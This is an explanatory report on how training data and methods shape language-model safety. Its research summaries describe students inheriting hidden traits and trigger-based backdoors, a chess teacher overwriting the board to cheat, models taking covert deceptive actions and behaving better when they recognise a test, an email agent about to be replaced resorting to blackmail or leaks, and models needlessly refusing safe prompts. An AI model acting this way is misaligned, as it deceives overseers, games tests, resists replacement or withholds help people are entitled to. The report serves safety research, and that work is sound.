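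None of these experiments tested a share of bad answers as low as 0.05%, and most used a single kind of bad answer, whereas the replies a real filter misses would be more mixed. The number of bad examples may also be a poor guide to their effect. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) traced misbehaviour back to individual training examples and found that they differed in how much they contributed, so sorting them into good and bad was too simple. Leaving 500 harmful replies in a million might do no noticeable harm, but the evidence doesn't establish a safe level.

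Fine-tuning on good examples can undo much of the damage. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model they had trained on insecure code on about 120 examples of secure code, which brought its misalignment score down to 0.1%. Correct health advice worked nearly as well. But when Dubiński and colleagues tried a similar repair with 10,000 good conversations, the Python instruction still produced misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often as the plain questions.

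### Traits that no example mentions

A filter that removed every bad answer would prevent emergent misalignment, but it might not stop subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that appears unrelated to that trait.

In an experiment reported in 2025, Cloud and colleagues told one model, the teacher, to love owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They threw out replies that weren't just numbers in the requested format, then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the rest. The teacher and student came from the same base model. The student never saw the instruction about owls, but after training it often named the owl as its favourite animal.

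A content filter finds nothing to remove here, because no single list of numbers refers to an owl. The instruction makes some continuations slightly more likely, and the student learns from these small differences over thousands of examples.

Cloud and colleagues also proved that one sufficiently small training step on anything the teacher writes moves the student towards the teacher, provided they started with the same weights. A simplified version of the argument goes as follows. Let the student have weights $\theta$ and the teacher $\theta + \delta$, where the small change $\delta$ carries the trait. For an input $x$, their outputs differ by roughly $J_x \delta$, where $J_x$ is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. A training step of size $\eta$ that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

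$$\Delta\theta = \eta \, J_x^\top J_x \, \delta$$

To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, multiply it by $\delta$:

$$\delta^\top \Delta\theta = \eta \, \lVert J_x \delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The result is never negative, whatever the input is about. The argument doesn't guarantee that the trait will show in the student's behaviour, and it fails if the two models started with different weights.

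In the owl experiment, the teacher was only given an instruction, so its weights hadn't changed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that such an instruction works much like adding one fixed vector to the model's internal activity. The student learns a similar vector during fine-tuning.

The need for a shared base model offers limited protection, since a company's new model may well come from the same base as the earlier ones that answered its users. Preferences can also pass between models with different bases. Draganov and colleagues had a teacher model with a preference, such as a fondness for the United Kingdom, answer ordinary instructions. They removed answers that referred to the country, partly with an LLM judge that knew what to look for, but students from other model families still picked up the preference. *Regularization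 Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports that later researchers found faint traces of the preference in the text, which people and LLM judges could often identify. Some of this hidden transfer may therefore come from ordinary content that the filter missed.

### From owls to cheating

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether traits more complicated than a harmless love of owls could pass in the same way. They steered a teacher to cheat at a computer chess game, for instance by overwriting the position on the board, and then had it write number sequences. A student trained on those sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model. Students trained on numbers from teachers without the cheating tendency tried to cheat in at most 7.3% of games.

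They also trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. After training on number sequences the teacher generated, the student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none of the prompts with men's names. This is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a specific trigger is present, and an evaluator who didn't know the trigger could easily miss it.

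In both of these results, the student learned from the probabilities that the teacher gave to its 32 most likely next fragments of text, which hold more information than the written text. A developer can get these probabilities from its own model, but ordinary chat logs don't contain them. In another experiment, a teacher that was good at counting letters answered unrelated instructions, and training on only the text of its answers raised the student's counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%.

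### What limits the effect

The training method matters a great deal. Feng and colleagues repeated the animal experiment with cats and 25,800 number sequences. When they adjusted all of the student's weights, it named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time. When they instead used low-rank adaptation (LoRA) with the smallest possible add-on, it did so 87% of the time. LoRA needs less computing power because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only a small add-on.

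The preference for cats transferred more strongly with LoRA than with training that adjusted all the weights, even though LoRA restricts how much the model can change. Penalties that keep the weights close to their starting values also strengthened the transfer. The researchers suggest that a preference for cats is a simple change that helps to fit all the sequences at once, and that restricted training favours simple changes over memorising examples. More data also strengthened the transfer, and with 500,000 sequences the preference passed strongly even when they adjusted all the weights. A developer who tests a dataset with one training method therefore can't assume it is safe to use with another.

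Earlier experiments, summarised in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), found that paraphrasing the prompts and mixing data from several teachers can weaken the transfer. A more targeted defence limits how far the student moves in the direction of a known trait during training. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and Fan, 2026) reports that this method cut the transfer of malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45% with little loss of performance on the main task. But the developer has to know which trait to look for.

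Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, developed a method that doesn't need this knowledge. They have one teacher produce several datasets on different tasks, and they fine-tune a fresh copy of the same base model on each. The skills the copies learn vary with the task, whereas a hidden trait should change all of them in much the same way. If $\bar\Delta$ is the average change in the weights and $S$ measures how the changes vary between datasets, the estimated direction of the trait is proportional to

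$$S^{-1}\bar\Delta$$

Multiplying by $S^{-1}$ gives less weight to the directions in which the copies differ and leaves what they share. The researchers then amplify the model's change along the estimated direction and read what it writes. In their tests, the models began to mention the hidden favourite animal in answers to unrelated questions. Removing the direction suppressed the preference with almost no loss in performance on the tasks.

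The method always returns a direction, even when there is no hidden trait, so a person still has to judge what the exaggerated model is doing. Egan and colleagues have tested it only on preferences for animals. A tendency to agree with users about their medicines might be harder to recognise, particularly if the teacher shows it on only some subjects.

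## How much does preference data reduce harmful answers?

Filtering requires judging each answer on its own, whereas preference data only requires comparing answers. A reviewer comparing the two answers about the blood-pressure tablets only has to pick the careful one, without saying how dangerous the agreeable one is. From thousands of such choices, a developer can estimate a score for any answer.

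### From choices to scores

Developers usually get these scores from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a reward $r(x, y)$, and assumes that the chance of someone preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, A) - r(x, B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

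The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. If the two answers have the same reward, reviewers should choose each one half the time. If the careful answer's reward is 1 point higher, they should choose it 73% of the time, and if it is 3 points higher, 95% of the time.

To train a reward model, a developer adjusts its weights until its predicted probabilities fit the reviewers' choices as closely as possible. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to write answers with high rewards, usually adding a penalty for moving far from the starting model, because the reward model is only reliable for answers like those it was trained on.

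Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the separate reward model. They started from a known result about the chatbot that strikes the best balance between the reward and this penalty. Its probabilities $\pi$ satisfy

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt. It therefore cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and the chatbot's own probabilities can take the place of the rewards in the Bradley-Terry formula. This gives the DPO loss for one pair:

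$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[g(y_w) - g(y_l)]\big), \qquad g(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, gives answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability for a frozen copy of the model from before DPO. So $g(y)$ is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if it has made it less likely. A larger $\beta$ strengthens the penalty, which keeps the model closer to the copy. Training adjusts $\theta$ to minimise the average loss over all pairs.

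### One pair in numbers

Before training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so the ratio inside $g$ is 1 for both answers, its logarithm is 0, and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69. Suppose that after some training the careful answer is 7.4 times as likely as in the frozen copy, and the agreeable answer a twentieth as likely. The natural logarithms of these ratios are about 2 and −3. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common choice, the number inside $\sigma$ is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5. Since $\sigma(0.5)$ is about 0.62, the loss has fallen to 0.47.

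The next update on this pair will also be weaker, because its strength depends on the probability the formula assigns to the wrong choice, which has fallen from 0.5 to 0.38. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler method without this weighting could make the model's writing incoherent.

However, the loss depends only on the gap between the two logarithms. If they were −2 and −7, the loss would still be 0.47, although the model would be less likely to give the careful answer than before training. The lost probability would have gone to answers outside the pair, which might be good or bad.

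A model can have good training metrics and still comply with harmful requests. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a small Brazilian Portuguese model, describes three failed attempts to use DPO to stop the model complying with such requests. In one, the training metrics were nearly perfect, yet the model refused none of 16 harmful test requests. According to the report, this happened because the metrics compare two existing answers, whereas in use the model has to choose its own first word.

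### Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known preference dataset about harm. Crowdworkers chatted with Anthropic's models and chose between two replies at each turn. In the helpfulness conversations, they asked for help with any text-based task and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the red-team conversations, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, such as help with planning a bank robbery, and picked the *more harmful* reply. The conversation continued from that reply so that they could push the model further. The researchers collected about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 red-team comparisons, and let the workers decide what counted as harmful.

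Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data remained very helpful and were far harder to provoke into harmful answers than models trained only for helpfulness. *Constitutional AI* (2022), in which Anthropic replaced the human harmlessness labels with AI-written ones, also calls the earlier gain in harmlessness significant. But Bai and colleagues mainly had crowdworkers compare models, so their results rank the models but don't measure how often each gives a harmful answer.

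The goals of helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. A reward model trained mainly on data for one did much worse than chance on data for the other, which makes sense, since the most helpful answer to someone planning a bank robbery is also the most harmful. Training on a mixture largely solved this for the reward models, but the chatbots were harder to fix. Earlier in the project, many of them gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

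Bai and colleagues thought that harmlessness was easier to learn. A model can score well on hostile prompts by recognising them and saying "I can't answer that", whereas being helpful takes more skill. Their data collection made this worse, because workers kept picking the more harmful reply, so the later turns of a conversation rarely showed a good one. The researchers had hoped for a model that would explain its objections and perhaps change the user's mind, which they called "hostage negotiation". They reduced the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in training, and advised others to have workers pick the best reply instead.

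### What an audit of the data found

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, read roughly 4,200 of the replies labelled less harmful in the dataset. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning the model refused on safety grounds or explained what was wrong with the request. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for instance by writing nonsense or repeating the question. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and had been labelled less harmful only because the alternative was worse.

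The researchers then trained three small, old models, which they chose because none had been through extensive safety training. They fine-tuned each on the preferred answers and then used DPO. The table shows how often the models refused prompts from XSTest, which contains unsafe requests and harmless ones that sound unsafe.

| Model | Training data | Refused unsafe prompts | Refused safe prompts |
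|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | Helpful part only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 Large | Full dataset | 61.2% | 33.7% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpful part only | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Full dataset | 44.2% | 16.0% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpful part only | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| OPT 2.7B | Full dataset | 62.5% | 26.0% |

The harmlessness data clearly made the models refuse more unsafe requests, but it also made them refuse between a sixth and a third of the safe ones. Some of these refusals probably had nothing to do with safety. Chehbouni and colleagues detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", and the trained models often apologised for not understanding the question, much like the failed replies in the data.

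Needless refusals also varied with the group a question mentioned. GPT-2 refused 92% of safe questions about discrimination that mentioned African Americans and 88% that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 30% with the word "young" and 20% with "older". Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" are more common in the red-team conversations, whereas "young" and "old" are more common in the helpful ones, so the models may have learned to treat mentions of some groups as a sign of danger. Removing every conversation whose prompt contained one of 50 such words reduced GPT-2's refusals of safe XSTest prompts to 23.2%, but also reduced its refusals of unsafe prompts to 49.2%. The removal didn't help Pythia.

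One reply to the audit is that a comparison can be useful even if the preferred answer isn't good. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, supports this. SFT on the preferred answers from its preference data lowered the model's scores on every test, but DPO on the same pairs improved the model. The audit's training began with SFT on the preferred answers, which may have caused some of the clumsy refusals. Even so, pairs of bad answers don't show the model what to say instead, a problem Meta's BlenderBot team also ran into.

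Developers can also collect better data, but researchers still use this dataset. For example, *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) uses it with a much newer model, Qwen3-8B.

### Scoring harm separately

Annotators who can only label one answer "better" have to weigh harm against helpfulness. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by having them judge the two separately. In its example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. One answer refuses and mentions the legal risks, and the other gives a full, well-organised response. An annotator can mark the full response as both more helpful and more harmful. Annotators also label each answer as safe or unsafe by checking it against 14 categories of harm.

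Annotators agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety when they judged each separately, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference. The improvement is modest, but the separate labels also did better in quality checks, where researchers approved at least 90% of them and fewer than 80% of the overall labels.

Dai and colleagues trained a reward model $R$ on the helpfulness labels and a cost model $C$ on the harm labels. The cost should be above zero for an unsafe answer and below zero for a safe one. The chatbot then has to become as helpful as possible while keeping its average cost under a limit:

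$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}[R(x, y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x, y)] + d \le 0$$

The developer sets $d$, and a higher value makes the limit stricter. The algorithm trains the model on $R - \lambda C$, where $\lambda$ is the weight on harm. If the average cost is too high, $\lambda$ rises. Once the model meets the limit, $\lambda$ falls and training gives more weight to helpfulness. The researchers tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100, and none worked as well. Very high or low weights improved either helpfulness or safety but worsened the other.

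"Safe RLHF" describes three rounds of training Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot, on human preference data. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's answers to be harmful, and 2.45% of the final model's. Human judges also found the final model more helpful. The drop is very large, but Alpaca-7B had a lot of room for improvement. The test prompts also came mostly from lists of harms and from the red-teaming that supplied training prompts, so the results are little guide to how often the model needlessly refuses everyday questions.

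*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar but larger dataset of 265,000 question-answer pairs, covering 19 kinds of harm and three levels of severity. The researchers trained some models on overall preferences and others on separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness. For a model based on Llama 2, the version trained on overall preferences beat the original on harmlessness in 88.6% of comparisons and on helpfulness in 84.3%. Training on separate preferences raised these figures to 94.0% and 87.4%. For the oldest model, the harmlessness win rate was nearly the same with either method (86.1% and 86.5%). The researchers also used a different algorithm for each kind of label, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

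Later papers criticise the cost model and the limit. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that learning from comparisons forces the cost model to rate one of two harmless answers as more harmful. This is a smaller problem for Dai and colleagues' cost model because they also trained it on the safe and unsafe labels, which should push both answers' scores below zero. In the later rounds, however, it still put about one answer in seven on the wrong side of zero.

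*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) objects that the method gives no formal guarantee that the trained model will meet the limit. A model that meets it may still give some very harmful answers, because the limit applies to the average cost. If $d$ is zero, nine answers with a cost of −1 and one very harmful answer with a cost of 5 average −0.4, so the model meets the limit.

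### Newer results depend on what the pairs reward

Chehbouni and colleagues argue that researchers too often treat needless refusals as an unavoidable result of making models safe, when poor data or crude objectives may be the cause. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) supports this with an experiment in Hausa, a West African language. After SFT on the study's best data, a model refused 40.5% of harmless prompts. Adding DPO, a form of preference training, cut this to 11.0%. The model refused every harmful prompt in the test both before and after DPO.

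The wording of the preferred answer can matter too. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a first attempt that paired the model's unsafe answers with refusals written by people. This made the model refuse too much and forget other things it had learned. Instructing the model to write the preferred refusals itself avoided both problems. The report's explanation is that the model gave the human wording a very low probability, so training had to change the model a great deal to make that wording probable.

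Preference training can also make a model less safe. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 3 after different stages of its training. The table gives the share of final answers that an LLM judge marked unsafe on two sets of harmful requests. The Think version writes out its reasoning before it answers.

| Stage of the 7B model | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
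|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 15.3% |

SFT brought most of the improvement. DPO then raised the unsafe rate in both versions. Reinforcement learning later brought the Think version's rate on SORRY-Bench below its post-SFT level, but the other three final rates were still higher than after SFT.

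The way OLMo 3's developers made the preference pairs may explain this. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes 125,000 pairs in which a large Qwen3 model wrote the preferred answer and a very small one wrote the rejected answer. A GPT model judged the answers in another 125,000 pairs. The Qwen3 pairs treat an answer as better only because the larger model wrote it. A larger model may well give a fuller answer to a harmful request, in which case DPO would reward the fuller answer. The same study found that OLMo 3 agreed with users' mistaken views more than twice as often after DPO.

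### Why refusals wear off

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, measured this loss in a more controlled experiment. They gave a one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 SFT on 100,000 examples, some of which taught it to refuse harmful requests. They then applied DPO with 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset about the general quality of answers. The model's refusal rate for harmful requests fell by an average of 32 percentage points across three tests, ranging from 12 points on one to 52 on another. Refusals also fell when they replaced DPO with reinforcement learning on a harmless arithmetic task, finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers.

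Earlier studies cited by Latif and colleagues suggest that safety training can act mainly on the first few words of an answer, where a model starts to refuse or comply, and have much less effect on the rest. Later training may then weaken refusals just by changing those first words, even if its examples are harmless and nobody intends any damage.

Adding safety text at the end of pretraining offers some protection. Lu and colleagues trained a version of their model whose last 500 million tokens (fragments of text), about 1% of its pretraining, consisted of harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts. After SFT, this version refused no more often than the ordinary one, but DPO then reduced its refusals by 24 points, compared with 32 for the ordinary version. The safety text had to come last to have this effect, and it made almost no difference when it was only a few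 hundredths of a percent of the pretraining data.

A developer can also try to restore the lost safety. Latif and colleagues trained a small reasoning model on only 30 prompts, rewarding it for both refusing harmful requests and helping with harmless ones. The model's output became safer with little loss of accuracy in mathematics, but the same LLM judge scored outputs during both training and testing.

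These findings mean that the order of training matters. A developer who uses preference data to reduce harmful answers and then trains the model for another purpose should repeat the safety tests.

### When reviewers disagree

Reviewers often disagree about which answer is better. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on only about 63% of a sample of comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model turns such disagreement into a small difference in reward. If 60% of reviewers choose answer A, its reward is 0.41 points higher than B's. The difference is the same whether everyone finds the choice difficult or 60% are sure of A and 40% are sure of B. A chatbot that learns from these rewards will tend to follow the majority.

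People with different tastes may still agree on what is dangerous, and Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, studied how to recover this shared rule without asking about safety separately. They assume that each person's reward for an action has two parts. One reflects personal taste, and the other is a penalty $K$ for anything unsafe, which is the same for everyone. If taste can add or subtract at most $m$ points at each of $L$ steps, everyone will prefer any safe sequence of actions to any unsafe one, provided that

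$$K > 2Lm$$

Taste can favour the unsafe sequence by at most $2Lm$ points, so a larger penalty always outweighs it. Lin and Brown proved that a single reward model trained on unlimited comparisons from such a crowd will also rank every safe sequence above every unsafe one.

This reward model still mixes the safety rule with the crowd's preferences. Lin and Brown also proved that if one group supplies a large enough share of the comparisons, the reward model learns exactly that group's ranking. Using the reward model for a new task would then push the system towards the behaviour the majority prefers as well as towards safety.

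One approach sorts the preference comparisons by the tastes they seem to reflect and learns a separate behaviour for each. A second system then learns a new task by switching between these behaviours. It receives no reward for safety, but each behaviour it can choose should already follow the shared safety rule.

In six simulated control tasks, the method reduced safety violations by 97% or 98% on average, depending on the version, compared with a system that pursued only the new task. Its task score was 92% or 93% of that achieved by a system that knew the true safety rule. Adding the ordinary reward model to the task reward, with equal weights, reduced violations by 95% but achieved only 82% of that system's task score.

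The language test was much simpler. The system chose between ready-made responses to one question, which is very different from training a chatbot to write its own answers. Two simulated users supplied 80% and 20% of the comparisons. They had different tastes, but both rejected harmful responses. The average safety cost fell from 0.24 to zero, while the task score fell from 0.95 to 0.75. In the control tasks, the safety results got worse when the researchers flipped some of the preference labels at random.

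Real reviewers may not share a rule as clear as the one Lin and Brown assume. The audit found that attempts to provoke harm in Anthropic's red-team conversations ranged from violent crime to a question about what the model would write in alphabet soup. Reviewers probably agree about the violent crime, but they are less likely to agree about the blood-pressure tablets, where a reviewer may miss the danger just as the user did.

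## Can a model become safer by training on its own answers?

Human reviewers are slow and can miss dangers, as users do. Self-training usually relies on software to judge the answers. The developer samples several answers to each prompt, scores them with this software, trains the model on those that pass, and repeats the process with the new model. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 2* covers a basic version called rejection sampling, which uses a reward model's scores to select better training data.

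A model asked about the blood-pressure tablets twenty times might give the agreeable answer fifteen times and mention the risk of stopping suddenly five times. Training the model on those five answers makes the warning more common. If none of the twenty answers mentions the risk, the judge has no answer containing the warning to select for training.

### What repeated selection does

Suppose a model gives answers of kind $i$ with probability $p_i$, and the judge accepts a share $a_i$ of them. If the next model copies the accepted answers exactly, its probabilities are

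$$p_i' = \frac{p_i a_i}{\sum_j p_j a_j}$$

The sum is the same for every kind of answer, so it cancels when one kind is divided by another:

$$\frac{p_i'}{p_k'} = \frac{p_i}{p_k} \cdot \frac{a_i}{a_k}$$

Each round therefore multiplies the odds of one kind of answer against another by the ratio of their acceptance rates.

Suppose 5% of a model's answers have a fault that the judge catches 90% of the time, and 1% have another fault that it always misses. The judge accepts all the good answers.

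| | Fault usually caught | Fault never seen | Total harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.00% | 1.00% | 6.00% |
| After one round | 0.52% | 1.05% | 1.57% |
| After two rounds | 0.05% | 1.05% | 1.10% |
| After three rounds | 0.01% | 1.05% | 1.06% |

The first round removes most of the harm. After the second, the judge accepts 99.95% of answers, which leaves it almost nothing to remove, even though about one answer in a hundred is still harmful.

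A judge that rejects good answers makes this worse. If it rejected one good answer in ten and accepted every answer with the unseen fault, the share of answers with that fault would grow from 1% to about 3% over ten rounds.

Real training doesn't copy answers exactly. It also changes behaviour on other prompts, which can make self-training work much better or much worse than the formula predicts.

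### Critique and revision

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* avoids one limit of selection by having the model rewrite its bad answers. The researchers started with an assistant trained only to be helpful and gave it red-team prompts. In one example, the user wanted to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommended an app. The researchers then asked the model to identify what was harmful in its reply and rewrite it. The new reply warned that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and could be illegal.

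In "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", a model critiqued and revised its own answers several times, each time using a principle drawn at random from a short list, the "constitution". The researchers then used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train a model on the final revisions. In a second stage, this model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and a language model chose the one that better fitted a principle. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and on human choices about helpfulness, then used it for reinforcement learning.

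The only human guidance about harm was the list of about ten principles, which the researchers admit they chose in a fairly ad hoc way. Crowdworkers still judged the resulting 52-billion-parameter models less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human harm labels. However, the researchers had told the crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, so some of the advantage may come from explaining refusals better.

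Revision can produce a good answer even when every sampled answer was bad, but only if the model's critique identifies the problem. If the model hasn't learned that suddenly stopping some blood-pressure drugs is dangerous, its critique won't include that risk.

### Teaching the policy itself

In Constitutional AI, the principles help to produce the training data, but the trained model never sees them. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches the model the text of a safety policy and how to reason about it:

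1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers, to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It gives the model safety-related prompts along with the relevant policy text, and the model writes its reasoning and an answer.
3. A reward model with access to the policy filters the results. OpenAI removes the policy text from the prompts and uses SFT to train the model on the remaining reasoning and answers.
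4. In reinforcement learning, the same reward model scores the model's new answers.

After training, the model can recall and apply the policy without having it in the prompt. OpenAI used the method for its o-series models, including o1. The o1 system card (OpenAI, 2024) compares o1 with GPT-4o, using software to grade the answers.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to difficult harmful requests | 71.3% | 92% |
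| Safe answers in highly toxic WildChat conversations | 94.5% | 98% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts answered | 92.4% | 94% |
| Safe answers to requests with images | 99% | 96% |
| Harmless requests with images answered | 48% | 96% |

On text, o1 was safer and refused slightly fewer harmless requests. With images, it refused far less often but gave slightly more unsafe answers. The comparison can't show how much of this came from deliberative alignment, because the two models differ in other ways, including o1's ability to reason before answering.

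*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives cleaner evidence. It describes the safety training for GPT-5, OpenAI's next version of the method, which keeps the policy-based SFT but changes the reward. Earlier training rewarded the model for correctly deciding whether to refuse. The new reward multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, both between 0 and 1. If the agreeable answer about the tablets scored 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, its reward would be 0.18, while a careful answer with scores of 0.5 and 0.9 would get 0.45. A severe violation scores zero for safety, so its reward is zero however helpful it is.

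The team trained two otherwise matched models, one with the new method and one with refusal training. Human reviewers rated 90% of the first model's answers as safe, against 87% for the second, and found the first model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. Clearly unsafe answers were also a third less common with the new method. The gain in safety was small, but it did not come with more refusals.

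OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), which followed work with the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, applied deliberative alignment to covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. The researchers taught the o3 model a short policy against deception. Across more than 180 test environments, its rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. On conversations resembling real ChatGPT use, deception fell by only about half, from 31.4% to 14.2%.

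The two results use different measures, so they aren't directly comparable. The training also made models more likely to recognise that they were being tested. When the researchers removed thoughts about being tested from a model's reasoning, the model took covert actions more often. Some of the thirtyfold improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

Training on reasoning can also leave old behaviour in place. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, fine-tuned six small models on safety reasoning written by larger ones. When a small model gave an unsafe answer, it often answered the same prompt safely in most of eight attempts. Its internal activity was also closer to the original model's when it answered unsafely. Picking the attempt least like the original model reduced successful attacks by an average of 28% to 35% on three tests,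 but somewhat worsened performance in mathematics and general knowledge. These models already produced many of the safer answers needed for another round of selection.

### Models that judge their own answers

OpenAI's filter can be a separate model, but a model can also judge its own answers. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Meta's Llama 2 70B write several answers to each prompt and score them. They used the scores to choose pairs of better and worse answers for DPO, then repeated the process with the new model. Over three rounds, the model improved both at following instructions and at judging answers, and it outperformed an early version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0.

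That result was about general quality, not safety. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reproduces a five-point scoring guide for this kind of training. An answer earns the first three points by being relevant, covering much of the question, and answering its basic elements usefully, so a full answer to a request for bomb-making instructions could earn all three.

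*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses an extreme case in which the model's score for an answer is the logarithm of the probability it already gives that answer. In the simplest version, one round of perfect training squares the odds between any two answers. If the model starts with a 60% chance of giving the agreeable answer about the tablets and a 40% chance of giving the careful one, the agreeable answer rises to 69% after one round and 84% after two. The score adds no new information, so training only makes the model's likelier answer more likely.

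Self-judging works better when the model checks answers against something more specific than its own taste. Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, gave Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model, a document describing how it should behave, adapted partly from the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2026. They also gave it short lists of subjects and possible failures. The model did the rest:

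1. It invented dilemmas and wrote them up in pairs that differed in one important fact, such as whether someone had authorised an action.
2. For each task, it wrote a checklist for grading answers, along with examples of good and bad ones. It then checked that the checklist told these apart and agreed with the document. It also attempted both tasks, and if it passed both easily, it had to make them harder.
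3. It wrote 16 answers to each accepted prompt with the document in view. It kept the answer that did best on the checklist among those that complied with every part of the document, or dropped the prompt if none complied.
4. It trained on the reasoning and answers it had kept, without the document in the prompt.

The researchers then tested the model on situations unlike its training conversations. In one honeypot evaluation, an email agent that is about to be replaced can blackmail someone, leak information or let someone die. The rate of such misconduct fell from 79.1% to 3.8%. A score for carrying out harmful requests with tools fell from 22.6 to 14.8, while the model did as well as before on harmless versions of the same tasks. Needless refusals on XSTest fell from 1.2% to 0.8%, but accuracy on a set of difficult science questions also fell, from 85.2% to 82.0%.

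In a reinforcement learning version of the method, rewarding answers only for following the general document raised the harmful tool-use score to 26.7. Rewarding them only for passing the checklists lowered the score to 16.1 but did little to reduce misconduct in the email scenarios. Multiplying the two rewards reduced both harmful tool use and email misconduct.

When Zhang and colleagues removed the document's principles on helpfulness, the model misbehaved less, but its score on harmless tool tasks fell from 76.6 to 66.8. They warn that self-training could also reinforce any flawed values that such a document contains.

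The model became safer partly by reasoning about what to do. With its reasoning turned off, misconduct in the email scenarios rose from 3.8% to 38.4%, still less than half the original model's rate. A developer who turns off reasoning to save money would lose much of the benefit. Zhang and colleagues ran only one round of training, so their experiment doesn't show whether the improvement would last or grow over further rounds.

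### Does safety survive repeated self-training?

The evidence is much less encouraging when developers use self-training to make models better at programming and other tasks. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested models trained with Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model sets itself coding problems and learns by solving them. They also tested a model trained on planning tasks from environments it had generated. All the models became less safe. When the researchers repeated the Absolute-Zero training on two models and tested them every ten steps, safety declined gradually over 200 steps.

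A computer-use agent in the same study practised on tasks related to its recent failures. After this training, it carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused and clicked on phishing sites it had previously avoided.

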